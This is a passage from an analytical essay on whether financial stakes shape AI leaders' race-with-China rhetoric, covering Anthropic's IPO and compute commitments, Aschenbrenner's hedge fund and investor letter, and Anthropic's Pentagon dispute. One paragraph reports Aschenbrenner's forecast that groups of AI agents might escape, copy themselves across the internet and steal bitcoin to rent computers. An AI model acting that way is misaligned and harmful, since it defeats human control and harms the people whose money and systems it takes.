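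Anthropic's positions on safety also carry a financial risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic warns its policy advocacy might bring investigations, worse treatment in government contracts or visa trouble for its staff, but says it will keep backing political groups and speaking out. This counts against the view that everything Anthropic says in public is meant to raise its share price. It is weak evidence about the company's statements on China, because the backlash is about regulation.

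### Four outcomes for a shareholder

A halt on building superhuman AI would not necessarily make Anthropic worthless, because a treaty might let it keep selling its existing models. Its revenue run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026. But the company has ordered computing power for a much bigger business. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, and *Anthropic IPO* (Business Today) puts the amount due within 12 months at more than $70 billion. If revenue stopped growing, most of it would go to computing bills.

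Anthropic can't easily get out of these agreements. Reuters counted at least $518 billion of commitments in the October version of the filing, according to *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. About 80 per cent of that was under contracts that Anthropic couldn't cancel, or had to pay for even if it didn't use the capacity. A government that ordered a halt might release companies from such contracts, but investors have no reason to rely on that.

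The table below is about a hypothetical Anthropic shareholder who cares only about the share price. The middle column lists evidence from filings and public statements, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Outcome | Evidence | Likely effect on the shares (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted race | Revenue is growing fast; computing commitments are near $900 billion; the political risks in the prospectus include possible nationalisation | Strong growth, with high costs and more danger of an accident or a government takeover |
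| Race with export controls | Anthropic asked the Senate for stricter controls on chips for China | Probably the best outcome: similar growth and weaker Chinese competitors |
| Agreed slower pace | Anthropic has said it would support one if its rivals joined | Unclear: slower growth, but less spending on new models and less risk that a rival overtakes it |
| Enforced halt | Anthropic warns that sweeping regulation could hurt it; most of its computing contracts bind it | A large fall, though not to zero if it could still sell existing models |

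Anthropic would probably do about as well financially in a race with export controls as in one without them, but a halt would probably be far worse for it than either. Its shareholders therefore have much more reason to fear a treaty that imposes a halt than to fear China getting better chips. Nvidia's shareholders, unlike Anthropic's, would prefer a race without export controls, because Nvidia wants to sell those chips, but they would dislike a halt at least as much.

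For most shareholders, the more urgent race is probably against other American companies. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. OpenAI could take Anthropic's customers long before any Chinese company did, and beating China wouldn't prevent that. But the goal of beating China gives every American company a patriotic reason not to slow down.

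An agreed slowdown is the hardest outcome to judge. If all the companies slowed together, each could spend less on its next model and earn money from its current one for longer, much as members of a cartel are protected from competition. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that on 4 June 2026, three days after confidentially submitting its share filing, Anthropic published its case for keeping the option of a pause. A cynic could have attributed either publishing or staying silent to self-interest. The benefit also depends on every company joining. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic will not slow down alone, which is consistent both with protecting its shareholders and with sincerely believing that a lone pause would achieve nothing.

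The table leaves out human extinction, the outcome that advocates of a halt fear most. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors can't profit from having predicted extinction, so the share price can hardly reflect the risk of it. Judging AI policy by its effect on the share price would therefore leave out the main argument for stopping.

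### The market in autumn 2026

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, as they should have if investors had taken the calls to slow down seriously. But Khaleej Times attributes the pressure on chipmakers and cloud companies to high valuations, the rising cost of AI infrastructure and Jensen Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia. Talk of slowing down may have made investors more nervous, but Khaleej Times does not list it as a cause, so the fall is not a reliable measure of what a slowdown would cost.

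In October, some current and prospective investors put Anthropic's expected value at about $1.5 trillion, down from around $2 trillion a week earlier, according to a Reuters report relayed by 24 Chasa. Amodei's call for a slower pace probably didn't cause the drop, because he had made it more than a month before and markets usually react to news within hours. Investors were also worried about whether the industry's huge spending would pay off. A slower pace might have reassured some of them, because it would have meant buying fewer chips.

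The flotation also suggests that investors did not expect a halt. They wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, and they paid a higher price than the company had first suggested, weeks after reading that its products might threaten humanity. They either thought governments would not stop AI development or considered the risk of a halt small enough to accept. A better test would be to compare how AI shares and the rest of the market moved in the first hours of trading after each serious call for a slowdown.

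OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, and had planned to go public later that year. Altman said the company delayed to address safety concerns. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that OpenAI is now considering a listing in 2027, and that on the day Anthropic set its IPO price, Altman warned that the race to build more powerful AI could encourage excessive risk-taking.

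The delay probably has some downside, because OpenAI's staff and investors must wait longer for an easy way to sell their shares. But the market for AI shares had weakened, and OpenAI's losses had deepened while Anthropic made a small operating profit in the spring, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A company with no safety concerns might also have waited. The delay also doesn't reduce OpenAI's interest in not being stopped, since its owners still hold their shares.

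### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's defenders reply that the founders don't intend to keep most of this money. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all the founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match their gifts. At the offer price, 80 per cent of the founders' remaining stakes would be about $111 billion, one of the largest charitable commitments ever, though each founder would still keep nearly $4 billion.

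He gave no deadline for the founders' gifts. So far, the public record shows much smaller transfers. Financial Express reports that Amodei can still vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds. Those shares would be worth about $384 million and make up 2 per cent of the shares listed under his name. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor can't take the money back but can recommend where it goes, and the law sets no general deadline for spending it. Some of his gifts may not appear in that figure, and giving away billions in shares would have been hard before there was a public market for them.

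Anthropic itself has also set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a charitable Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Those shares would be worth at least $55 billion at the flotation price.

The pledges make simple greed a less convincing explanation of what the founders say, but they do much less to remove the founders' interest in not being stopped. Someone who plans to give $16 billion to good causes may want the share price to stay high even more than someone who plans to spend it on himself, because he can tell himself that lives depend on it and that a halt would hurt the people he means to help. Research on motivated belief gives reason to worry about such comfortable justifications.

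The donations could create conflicts of interest among Anthropic's critics too. Some of the money will probably go to groups that work on AI safety, since many of the donors care about it. Those groups' budgets would then depend on Anthropic's share price, and an advocate of a halt who accepted such money would have a financial reason to soften their criticism of the company.

### Who could tell the company to stop

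Anthropic also points to rules that limit what shareholders can demand. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people the company affects. This lets them turn down profit more easily than directors of an ordinary company can, but it doesn't require them to. A board that thought racing was good for humanity could legally race.

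Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees whom the company describes as "financially disinterested", can elect and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share, which carries no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

This protects the company fairly well from outside investors. A fund manager who wanted Anthropic to drop its safety work could not outvote the founders, however many ordinary shares the fund bought. The special share has no financial value, but it gives control to the seven founders, who are among the largest individual shareholders and have about $20 billion each at stake.

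Mowshowitz thinks the trustees are good at corporate governance but not really an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, relays a harsher complaint that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. On that view, the company's decisions depend more on the need to raise money and keep up with competitors than on its formal safety commitments. The complaint is hard to check from outside because the board has never publicly had to choose between obeying the trust and protecting the share price.

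According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trustees with the support of employees, whose votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The value of those gifts would depend on the company continuing to operate, even though the employees would not be voting to enrich themselves.

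## Aschenbrenner's essay and his investment fund

Aschenbrenner's investment fund may have given him a financial motive for writing that America must win. He had no company with products to sell to the Pentagon and no founder's stake in Anthropic when he wrote it. But he announced the fund at about the time he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and he gave it the same name. Two years later it managed tens of billions of dollars, mostly in bets on the boom the essay had predicted.

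### From OpenAI to the fund

Aschenbrenner spent time with people who worried about AI long before he had an investment fund to promote. Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* that he helped found Columbia University's effective altruism group. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The charity collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's exchange in November 2022, and Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team the following year.

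OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Two months later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shown to three outside researchers for comments. He called this normal practice at the company. He thought OpenAI had really fired him over an earlier memo, in which he called its security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and algorithms. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the security concerns he had raised "did not lead to his separation".

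Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissal, but both sides agree that he raised security concerns while at OpenAI, so he was warning about foreign theft before he had a fund. A former colleague remembers him previewing themes from the essay in a talk to OpenAI's staff. Other former colleagues noticed how quickly he published the essay and launched the fund, and speculated that he had started preparing while still employed there.

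Sources differ on the fund's initial size and on when it started, which depends on what one counts as the start. Goldman writes that Aschenbrenner launched it at the same time as the essay, and describes the podcast interview as tied to the launch. The firm, Situational Awareness, gives its founding date as September 2024 on its website. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), a hostile but detailed summary of a letter he later sent to investors, dates the start to November 2024, with a little over $100 million. Barchart's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness surpasses 20 billion* puts the initial sum at a few hundred million dollars.

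These dates are compatible, since a new fund can easily take five months to go from announcement to first trades. June matters most for the conflict of interest, because by then he was telling the public how much an investor might make. He said on the podcast that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

Aschenbrenner disclosed the fund publicly. *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of a talk he gave on 30 September 2024, included a first-person biography in which he wrote that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He named Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as his four main backers. The same page summarised his chapter on why the free world must prevail, so readers could see both his argument and his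 financial interest. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that he married Amodei's chief of staff in 2026. He disclosed the tie to his investors, telling them that the couple never discuss confidential company information and that trades in Anthropic's shares now need advance clearance.

At least two of the backers knew Aschenbrenner before the essay came out. Patrick Collison reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. The backers had their own reasons to want AI to grow. Fortune (2026) notes that Friedman now leads AI products at Meta and that Gross helps run its AI infrastructure.

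### What investors made and lost

The fund gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025, according to Goldman, and by October it managed more than $1.5 billion. Barchart reports that by the end of May 2026 it had gained more than 1,000 per cent since launch, including about 270 per cent in 2026. If both figures are right, $100 invested at launch had grown to roughly $300 by the end of 2025.

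The fund's assets had grown much faster than that. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the letter, the fund opened 2026 with slightly more than $4 billion. None of the reported starting sums would reach $4 billion if tripled, so most of the growth up to then must have come from new clients' money and the returns on it. That matters for the charge against him because he was in his early twenties with no record in finance, and the essay had made him known to potential clients.

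In the first half of 2026, most of the fund's growth came from gains on its investments. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports a gain of 439 per cent for those six months and peak assets of $45 billion.

The fund had borrowed to make its bets larger, and Roytburg cites a Wall Street Journal report that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. Aschenbrenner gave less extreme figures in the letter, with bets on rising shares worth 1.6 times the fund's capital and bets on falling shares worth about as much as its capital. Both kinds of bet went wrong in July, when shares in the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55 to 65 per cent and shares in some of the software and outsourcing companies he had bet against rose by 30 to 50 per cent.

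His banks then asked for more collateral. He sold shares to raise it, and his sales pushed prices down further. Roytburg reports that he also tried to sell $3.5 billion of his Anthropic stake, but the deal failed. On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's publicly traded shares for over 10 per cent less than their market value. The fund had lost 67 per cent in a month and survived with about $10 billion. A 67 per cent loss from $45 billion would have left nearly $15 billion, so unless clients also withdrew money, one of these widely repeated figures must be rough.

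Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that the fund lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*, a client who had $100 in the fund on 1 January had $539 at the end of June, and the 65 per cent loss reduced that to about $189.

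Later clients did much worse. Someone who put in $100 at the end of May, when the fund was up about 270 per cent, had roughly $51 by the end of September, and someone who joined a month later had $35. An original backer who withdrew nothing would still have had more than five times the initial investment, if Barchart's figures are right.

Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing and stopped betting against shares, and he is looking for a chief risk officer. Referring to risks to the fund, he promised his investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

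### Reading a Form 13F

Journalists often estimate the fund's size from Form 13F, the quarterly filing in which large American investment managers list certain holdings. Singh's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* reports that the filing for 30 September 2026 lists nine positions with a total stated value of $1.58 billion. That total is neither the value of the fund nor the amount the nine positions were worth.

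Four of the nine were call options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. A manager lists an option at the value of the shares it covers, so if a fund pays $10 million for options on $100 million of shares, the form shows $100 million. These four options covered shares worth about $1.04 billion, or two-thirds of the total, but probably cost much less. Managers list put options, which gain value when a share price falls, the same way, so anyone who adds up the column can count a bet against a company as money invested in it.

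The form also omits short sales (bets against shares made by borrowing and selling them), shares that trade only on foreign exchanges, and stakes in private companies. Anthropic was still private in September, and by then private investments made up most of what the fund had left, according to Singh. Goldman's claim that the filings also omit derivatives is too broad, because her own article mentions $459 million of call options on Intel from a filing in early 2025. That figure, too, would be the value of the underlying shares, not what the fund paid for the options.

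A filing is also out of date by the time it appears. The fund's largest listed shareholding on 30 September was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. SharonAI's shares fell by 58 per cent in October, before the filing became public. If the fund kept its positions, its return for all of 2026 could be well below 88.5 per cent.

### The letter of November 2026

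On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter, which a stock analyst posted online. In it he forecasts superintelligence in 2028 and writes enthusiastically about Anthropic. About half of the fund's remaining $10 billion was in Anthropic, according to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* (Stephan, 2026). Aschenbrenner had invested in early 2025, in a funding round that valued the company at about $60 billion. At the flotation price, the stake was worth 14.8 times its cost, according to Freedom Bunker's account of the letter.

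Aschenbrenner thinks Anthropic's revenue run rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027 if little holds back its growth. Analysts expected about $130 billion of revenue for that year, although a fast-growing company's run rate in December is always higher than its revenue for the full year. He puts the run rate at $420 billion even under "heavy" restrictions on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*.

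Aschenbrenner predicts that "a civilization of alien geniuses" will arrive by 2028, "barring a regulatory ban". Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion* takes this wording from excerpts on the financial blog ZeroHedge. Aschenbrenner applies the exception to the arrival of superintelligence, not to Anthropic's revenue forecast, though a ban would plainly ruin that forecast too.

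According to Freedom Bunker, Aschenbrenner gives a 10 per cent chance that governments shut AI down completely after a catastrophe, and thinks shares could then fall by 80 per cent. If the fund has $5 billion in Anthropic, it would lose $4 billion in a fall of that size. Making a shutdown one percentage point less likely would therefore be worth about $40 million to the fund on that holding alone.

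He worries much less about a slower pace. He expects 2027 to bring as much progress as three ordinary years, and he thinks share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 of an ordinary year's progress. If regulation held 2027 to two ordinary years' worth of progress, he would still consider his shares cheap. His financial interest therefore resembles that of Anthropic's founders, because he would lose a lot from a halt but perhaps nothing from an orderly slowdown.

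Parts of the letter are alarming about safety. He sees a reasonable chance that in 2027 groups of AI agents will escape, copy themselves across the internet and steal bitcoin to rent more computers. He thinks misuse is a real but manageable danger, because governments will respond with rules. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of "doom marketing" could accuse him of it too. But investors who read about a possible ban and an 80 per cent fall have been told about the main risk, which many fund managers don't volunteer.

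SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50 per cent within days of the letter leaking, according to the Hindustan Times column. This is the most direct evidence that his opinions can raise the value of what he owns. The fund's stake had probably shrunk to about $165 million by the middle of November, so if it had sold nothing, a rise of that size would have been worth roughly $80 million. He wrote for his own investors, and nothing suggests that he arranged the leak. Buyers were apparently responding to his view that spare computing power will soon be scarce and expensive, which they could accept without believing anything about China.

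### Which holdings need a race with China

The essay described trillions of dollars going into chips, data centres and power before 2030, and American electricity production growing by tens of per cent. Dubach recalls in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner thought only America's abundant natural gas could power the largest computing cluster he had in mind. The fund then bought shares in these industries. In June 2025 it held shares in Intel, Broadcom, the power company Vistra and the former Bitcoin miner Core Scientific, and it later invested heavily in memory chips and companies that rent out computing power.

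The fund owned nothing when Aschenbrenner published the essay, so he can't have written it to push up the price of shares the fund already held. He could have written it knowing roughly what he would buy. The entries in the last column of the table are inferences.

| What the essay predicted or urged | Holdings that fit | Would they gain without a race with China? |
|---|---|---|
| Much more electricity | Vistra, Bloom Energy | Yes, though fear of China might speed up permits |
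| Many more data centres | Core Scientific, CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN | Yes, from anyone who rents computing power |
| Many more chips | SK Hynix, Kioxia, Sandisk, Broadcom, Intel | Mostly yes; Intel is the likeliest exception |
| Strict security at the laboratories | None of these | Security would add to Anthropic's costs |
| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Chip, power and data-centre companies | They might sell to the project; Anthropic's owners could lose |

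Intel probably gained the most from rivalry between countries. Its shares rose in the summer of 2025 after the federal government invested in it and Nvidia then agreed to buy a $5 billion stake. The government wanted a strong American chipmaker partly because of China, so Intel's shareholders benefited from the mood that the essay encouraged. How much the essay contributed to the government's decision is unknown.

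Most of the other holdings needed only demand for computing power to make money. SK Hynix is South Korean, Kioxia is Japanese and SharonAI is Australian, which suggests that the fund's profits did not depend on an American victory. A race could even hurt a chipmaker with Chinese customers if the US government stopped it from selling to them. The bets against software companies, which The Free Press' *How to lose 35 billion* says included Salesforce and Intuit, depended on AI replacing those companies' products, regardless of which country developed the AI.

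News of Chinese progress could also hurt the portfolio. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors sold AI shares, fearing that China could now match American models for less money. Aschenbrenner and his director of research, Carl Shulman, bought because they thought the market had overreacted, according to Graham Duncan, an investor in the fund who also advises it. Someone who only wanted his shares to rise that week would have played down the Chinese threat.

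The essay's prediction of a government project is harder to reconcile with his holdings. He wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and expected the American government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Such a project posed little threat to the fund he launched in 2024, which planned to buy publicly traded companies, because the government would also need chips and electricity. But it is a considerable threat now that the fund has half its money in Anthropic. The government might pay shareholders generously if it took the company over, but they could hardly count on that.

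Aschenbrenner's prediction of a government project is weaker evidence that his advice was disinterested than it first appears, because he made it before he owned shares that such a project could devalue. His later purchase is puzzling if he still believed the prediction. Perhaps he had changed his mind about a takeover, thought he could sell in time, or expected Anthropic to stay privately owned in a looser partnership with the state.

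### A sales document, a bet or a route to influence

Many AI safety researchers saw the essay as a betrayal because they felt Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some of them "basically think he sold out". The fund's timing and the name it shares with the essay support their view. In the essay, Aschenbrenner compared AI with the first weeks of Covid, when the few people who understood what was coming could "buy masks and short the market". Duncan said he found the essay "provocative", and he put his own money into the fund.

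Aschenbrenner's argument about China could have helped him attract clients even though most of the fund's holdings didn't depend on a race. Another former OpenAI researcher thought he was gifted at telling powerful people a story that suited the moment, including that America had to beat China. National security officials passed the essay around. If the argument about China made him famous, and fame brought in the clients who supplied most of the fund's early growth, then he profited from race rhetoric even if none of its holdings depended on a race. This is the strongest link I know of between what he said about China and what he earned.

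That link still doesn't show why he wrote the chapter. Forecasting AGI by 2027 would probably have interested investors without any mention of China, and the backers who praised him to Goldman talked about his understanding of AI and his reaction to DeepSeek. His security memo also shows he was worried about foreign theft when raising the concern could only cause him trouble at work.

Aschenbrenner's friends describe the fund as a bet on what he already believed. Sholto Douglas, a former roommate, described it in Aschenbrenner's voice as "literally putting my money where my mouth is". The fund's spokesperson said almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in it. Shulman had been forecasting AI and working on its governance for years before he joined, which makes it less likely that the two men invented their views for clients. Aschenbrenner also kept to his forecasts after losing two-thirds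 of the fund in a month, but by then he had remaining clients to reassure and a very large Anthropic stake, so his persistence is weak evidence that he was sincere.

A manager's own money in a fund is good evidence that he believes in its investments, but it is less of a sacrifice than it sounds. Hedge fund managers usually take a share of their clients' gains and don't repay their losses. If Aschenbrenner's terms were normal, he stood to make far more from being right than he could lose from being wrong. He bet that AI would improve quickly and need a great deal of hardware. Someone who thought the Chinese threat was imaginary could have bought the same shares, so his bet is almost no evidence of whether he believes that America must win.

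A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that either Aschenbrenner had stopped thinking AI might destroy humanity or he was "arguably being disingenuous". But Aschenbrenner may also believe what he wrote, which is that AI could be catastrophic but is coming anyway, so a well-led American project is preferable. He might be wrong, and the belief is convenient given his investments, but it is consistent.

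Douglas also called the fund a "theory of change", meaning that it would earn Aschenbrenner a credible voice in finance. Douglas is not a neutral source, since he is Aschenbrenner's friend and works at Anthropic, which the fund partly owns. But Aschenbrenner did gain influence. During the DeepSeek sell-off, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Aschenbrenner has private discussions with technology executives and policymakers. According to the letter, his fund arranged the first meeting between Anthropic and SK Hynix.

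That meeting presumably helped an AI company get memory chips, and it brought together two companies in which the fund invested. It did not obviously contribute to safety. He may be saving his influence for the moment when superintelligence is close, but nobody can check that yet. He also took risks that could have destroyed that influence in July, which is strange for someone who wanted to be influential in 2028. But someone who expects everything to be decided within two or three years may feel he has to get rich quickly.

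Some in the effective altruism movement admire people who earn a fortune in order to give it away. A former strategist in the movement told Goldman that this didn't excuse Aschenbrenner, because a fund of that size is "meaningfully providing capital" to the industry. The complaint fits his investment in Anthropic's 2025 funding round, which gave money to the company, better than his purchase of Vistra shares on the stock exchange, where the money went to the sellers.

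In *chanamessinger's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic complains that the fund's backers seemed more interested in economic and technological progress than in the risks of AI, so the fund's incentives would probably work against slowing down for safety. The critic also hadn't come across a Chinese version of the essay, and thought that an American who declares a race first helps make sure there is one. The letter partly supports the critic's point about incentives. Aschenbrenner reckons his fund can now withstand a slowdown, but a halt would be a disaster for it.

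The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". But he worries that people in Washington who want to accelerate AI at all costs to beat China will now cite a former safety researcher in support, "even if Leopold doesn't believe that".

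## Acts that cost the speaker money

Outsiders can see what insiders have given up for their stated beliefs about China, even though they can't see what Amodei or Aschenbrenner privately believes. A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief because someone without that belief would not have made the same sacrifice. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of job applicants. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

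For an AI executive, the right comparison is with a cynic who has the same job and the same shares. An act is good evidence of sincerity if the cynic would have refused to do it, which requires four things:

- The cost was real, and not just a large number in a press release.
- The speaker foresaw it. An unexpected loss shows only that someone miscalculated.
- No other gain offset it. A company that drops one customer to win a bigger one has not made a sacrifice.
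- The act bears on the belief in question. An executive who resigns over animal testing has shown nothing about his views on China.

A lot of evidence doesn't count because it isn't relevant to whether the speaker believes in a race with China. Aschenbrenner, for instance, has nearly all his wealth in his fund, but most of his investments would pay off whether or not America had to beat China.

### The Pentagon's demand

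In September 2025, two months after Anthropic won its Pentagon award, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition Anthropic filed later. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the petition. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

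Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to drop those two safeguards as well. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, he threatened to stop using Claude and to penalise Anthropic further under national security powers. Amodei (2026) refused a day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the Pentagon had threatened both to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

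Amodei had different reasons for the two restrictions. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI that can turn commercially available records of people's movements and browsing into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

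The German broadcaster DW quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides were mainly arguing about who sets the limits.

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk in early March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

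| | Order under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Order under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Spring 2026 | Judge blocks the order on 26 March | Judges refuse to suspend the order on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Judge strikes it down on 27 August | Judges uphold it, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes, it covers sabotage by an adversary | No, it covers what a supplier does, whatever the reason |
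| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its terms. The Californian court found that it had no technical means of doing so. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it could train Claude to refuse, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* also quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, where she warned that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being branded a national security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors that rely on Claude.

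Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

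#### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract is less restrictive than this list, which sounds stricter than Anthropic's. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and prohibits the independent direction of autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control.

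OpenAI relied on technical control to enforce its limits. It runs the models on its own cloud, keeps its safety filters on and involves staff with security clearances. On 2 March it announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought data, the example Amodei had given. OpenAI also told the government that it shouldn't designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. The Decoder wrote that "all lawful" still left plenty of room for interpretation, and reported that people were wondering why the Pentagon had accepted such restrictions from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

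#### What the refusal shows

Anthropic's refusal cost it money, though the amount is uncertain. The Pentagon had committed only $2 million of its $200 million award at signing. But Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost billions in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. That month Anthropic also took its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. The reported trigger was a security flaw, so that loss shouldn't count as a cost of the refusal, although bad relations with Washington probably made matters worse.

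Hegseth had announced the penalties in advance, and Amodei listed them when he refused, so he foresaw much of the cost. Gains elsewhere may have offset it. Users rallied to Anthropic, and its Claude app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. The company's revenue then grew several times over. But Amodei could hardly have counted on OpenAI signing a deal the next day and taking the blame. If he had only wanted good publicity, he could have found a safer way to get it than defying the Pentagon a few months before a planned flotation.

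The refusal is therefore good evidence that Amodei cared about the two restrictions, but much weaker evidence about whether he believes America must beat China. OpenAI also argued that the armed forces needed strong AI because potential adversaries were adopting it, and it signed. Google and xAI had already joined OpenAI in agreeing to loosen safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American. Companies that made broadly similar arguments about national security reached opposite decisions, so belief in a race can't explain the difference. If anything, someone who thought winning was all that mattered would have given the Pentagon what it wanted.

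Amodei's refusal, which put him at odds with his own government over surveillance of Americans, is indirect evidence that he sincerely holds one premise of his race argument. His case for a lead depends on his fear of AI-powered authoritarianism, and Scientific American quotes him as supporting national defence except in ways that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". If he had invented that fear to sell a race with China, he would have had little reason to quarrel with his own government over surveillance. His objection to autonomous weapons isn't similar evidence, because it was mainly about reliability, which any careful manufacturer might worry about.

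### Turning away Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies with majority owners in China is more relevant to the race. In his statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei put the lost revenue at "several hundred million dollars". That is more than the ceiling of the Pentagon award, and at least a hundred times what the Pentagon committed at signing. If the figure is right, Anthropic's hawkish policy on China had probably cost it more by the end of 2025 than government agencies had paid it directly.

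The figure comes from Anthropic, and Amodei did not say what period it covers or how the company calculated it. Three hundred million dollars a year would have been about 3 per cent of the company's run rate at the end of 2025. A fast-growing company can survive losing that much, but few would give it up without a reason. Anthropic chose both the policy and its date, so it must have expected to lose customers.

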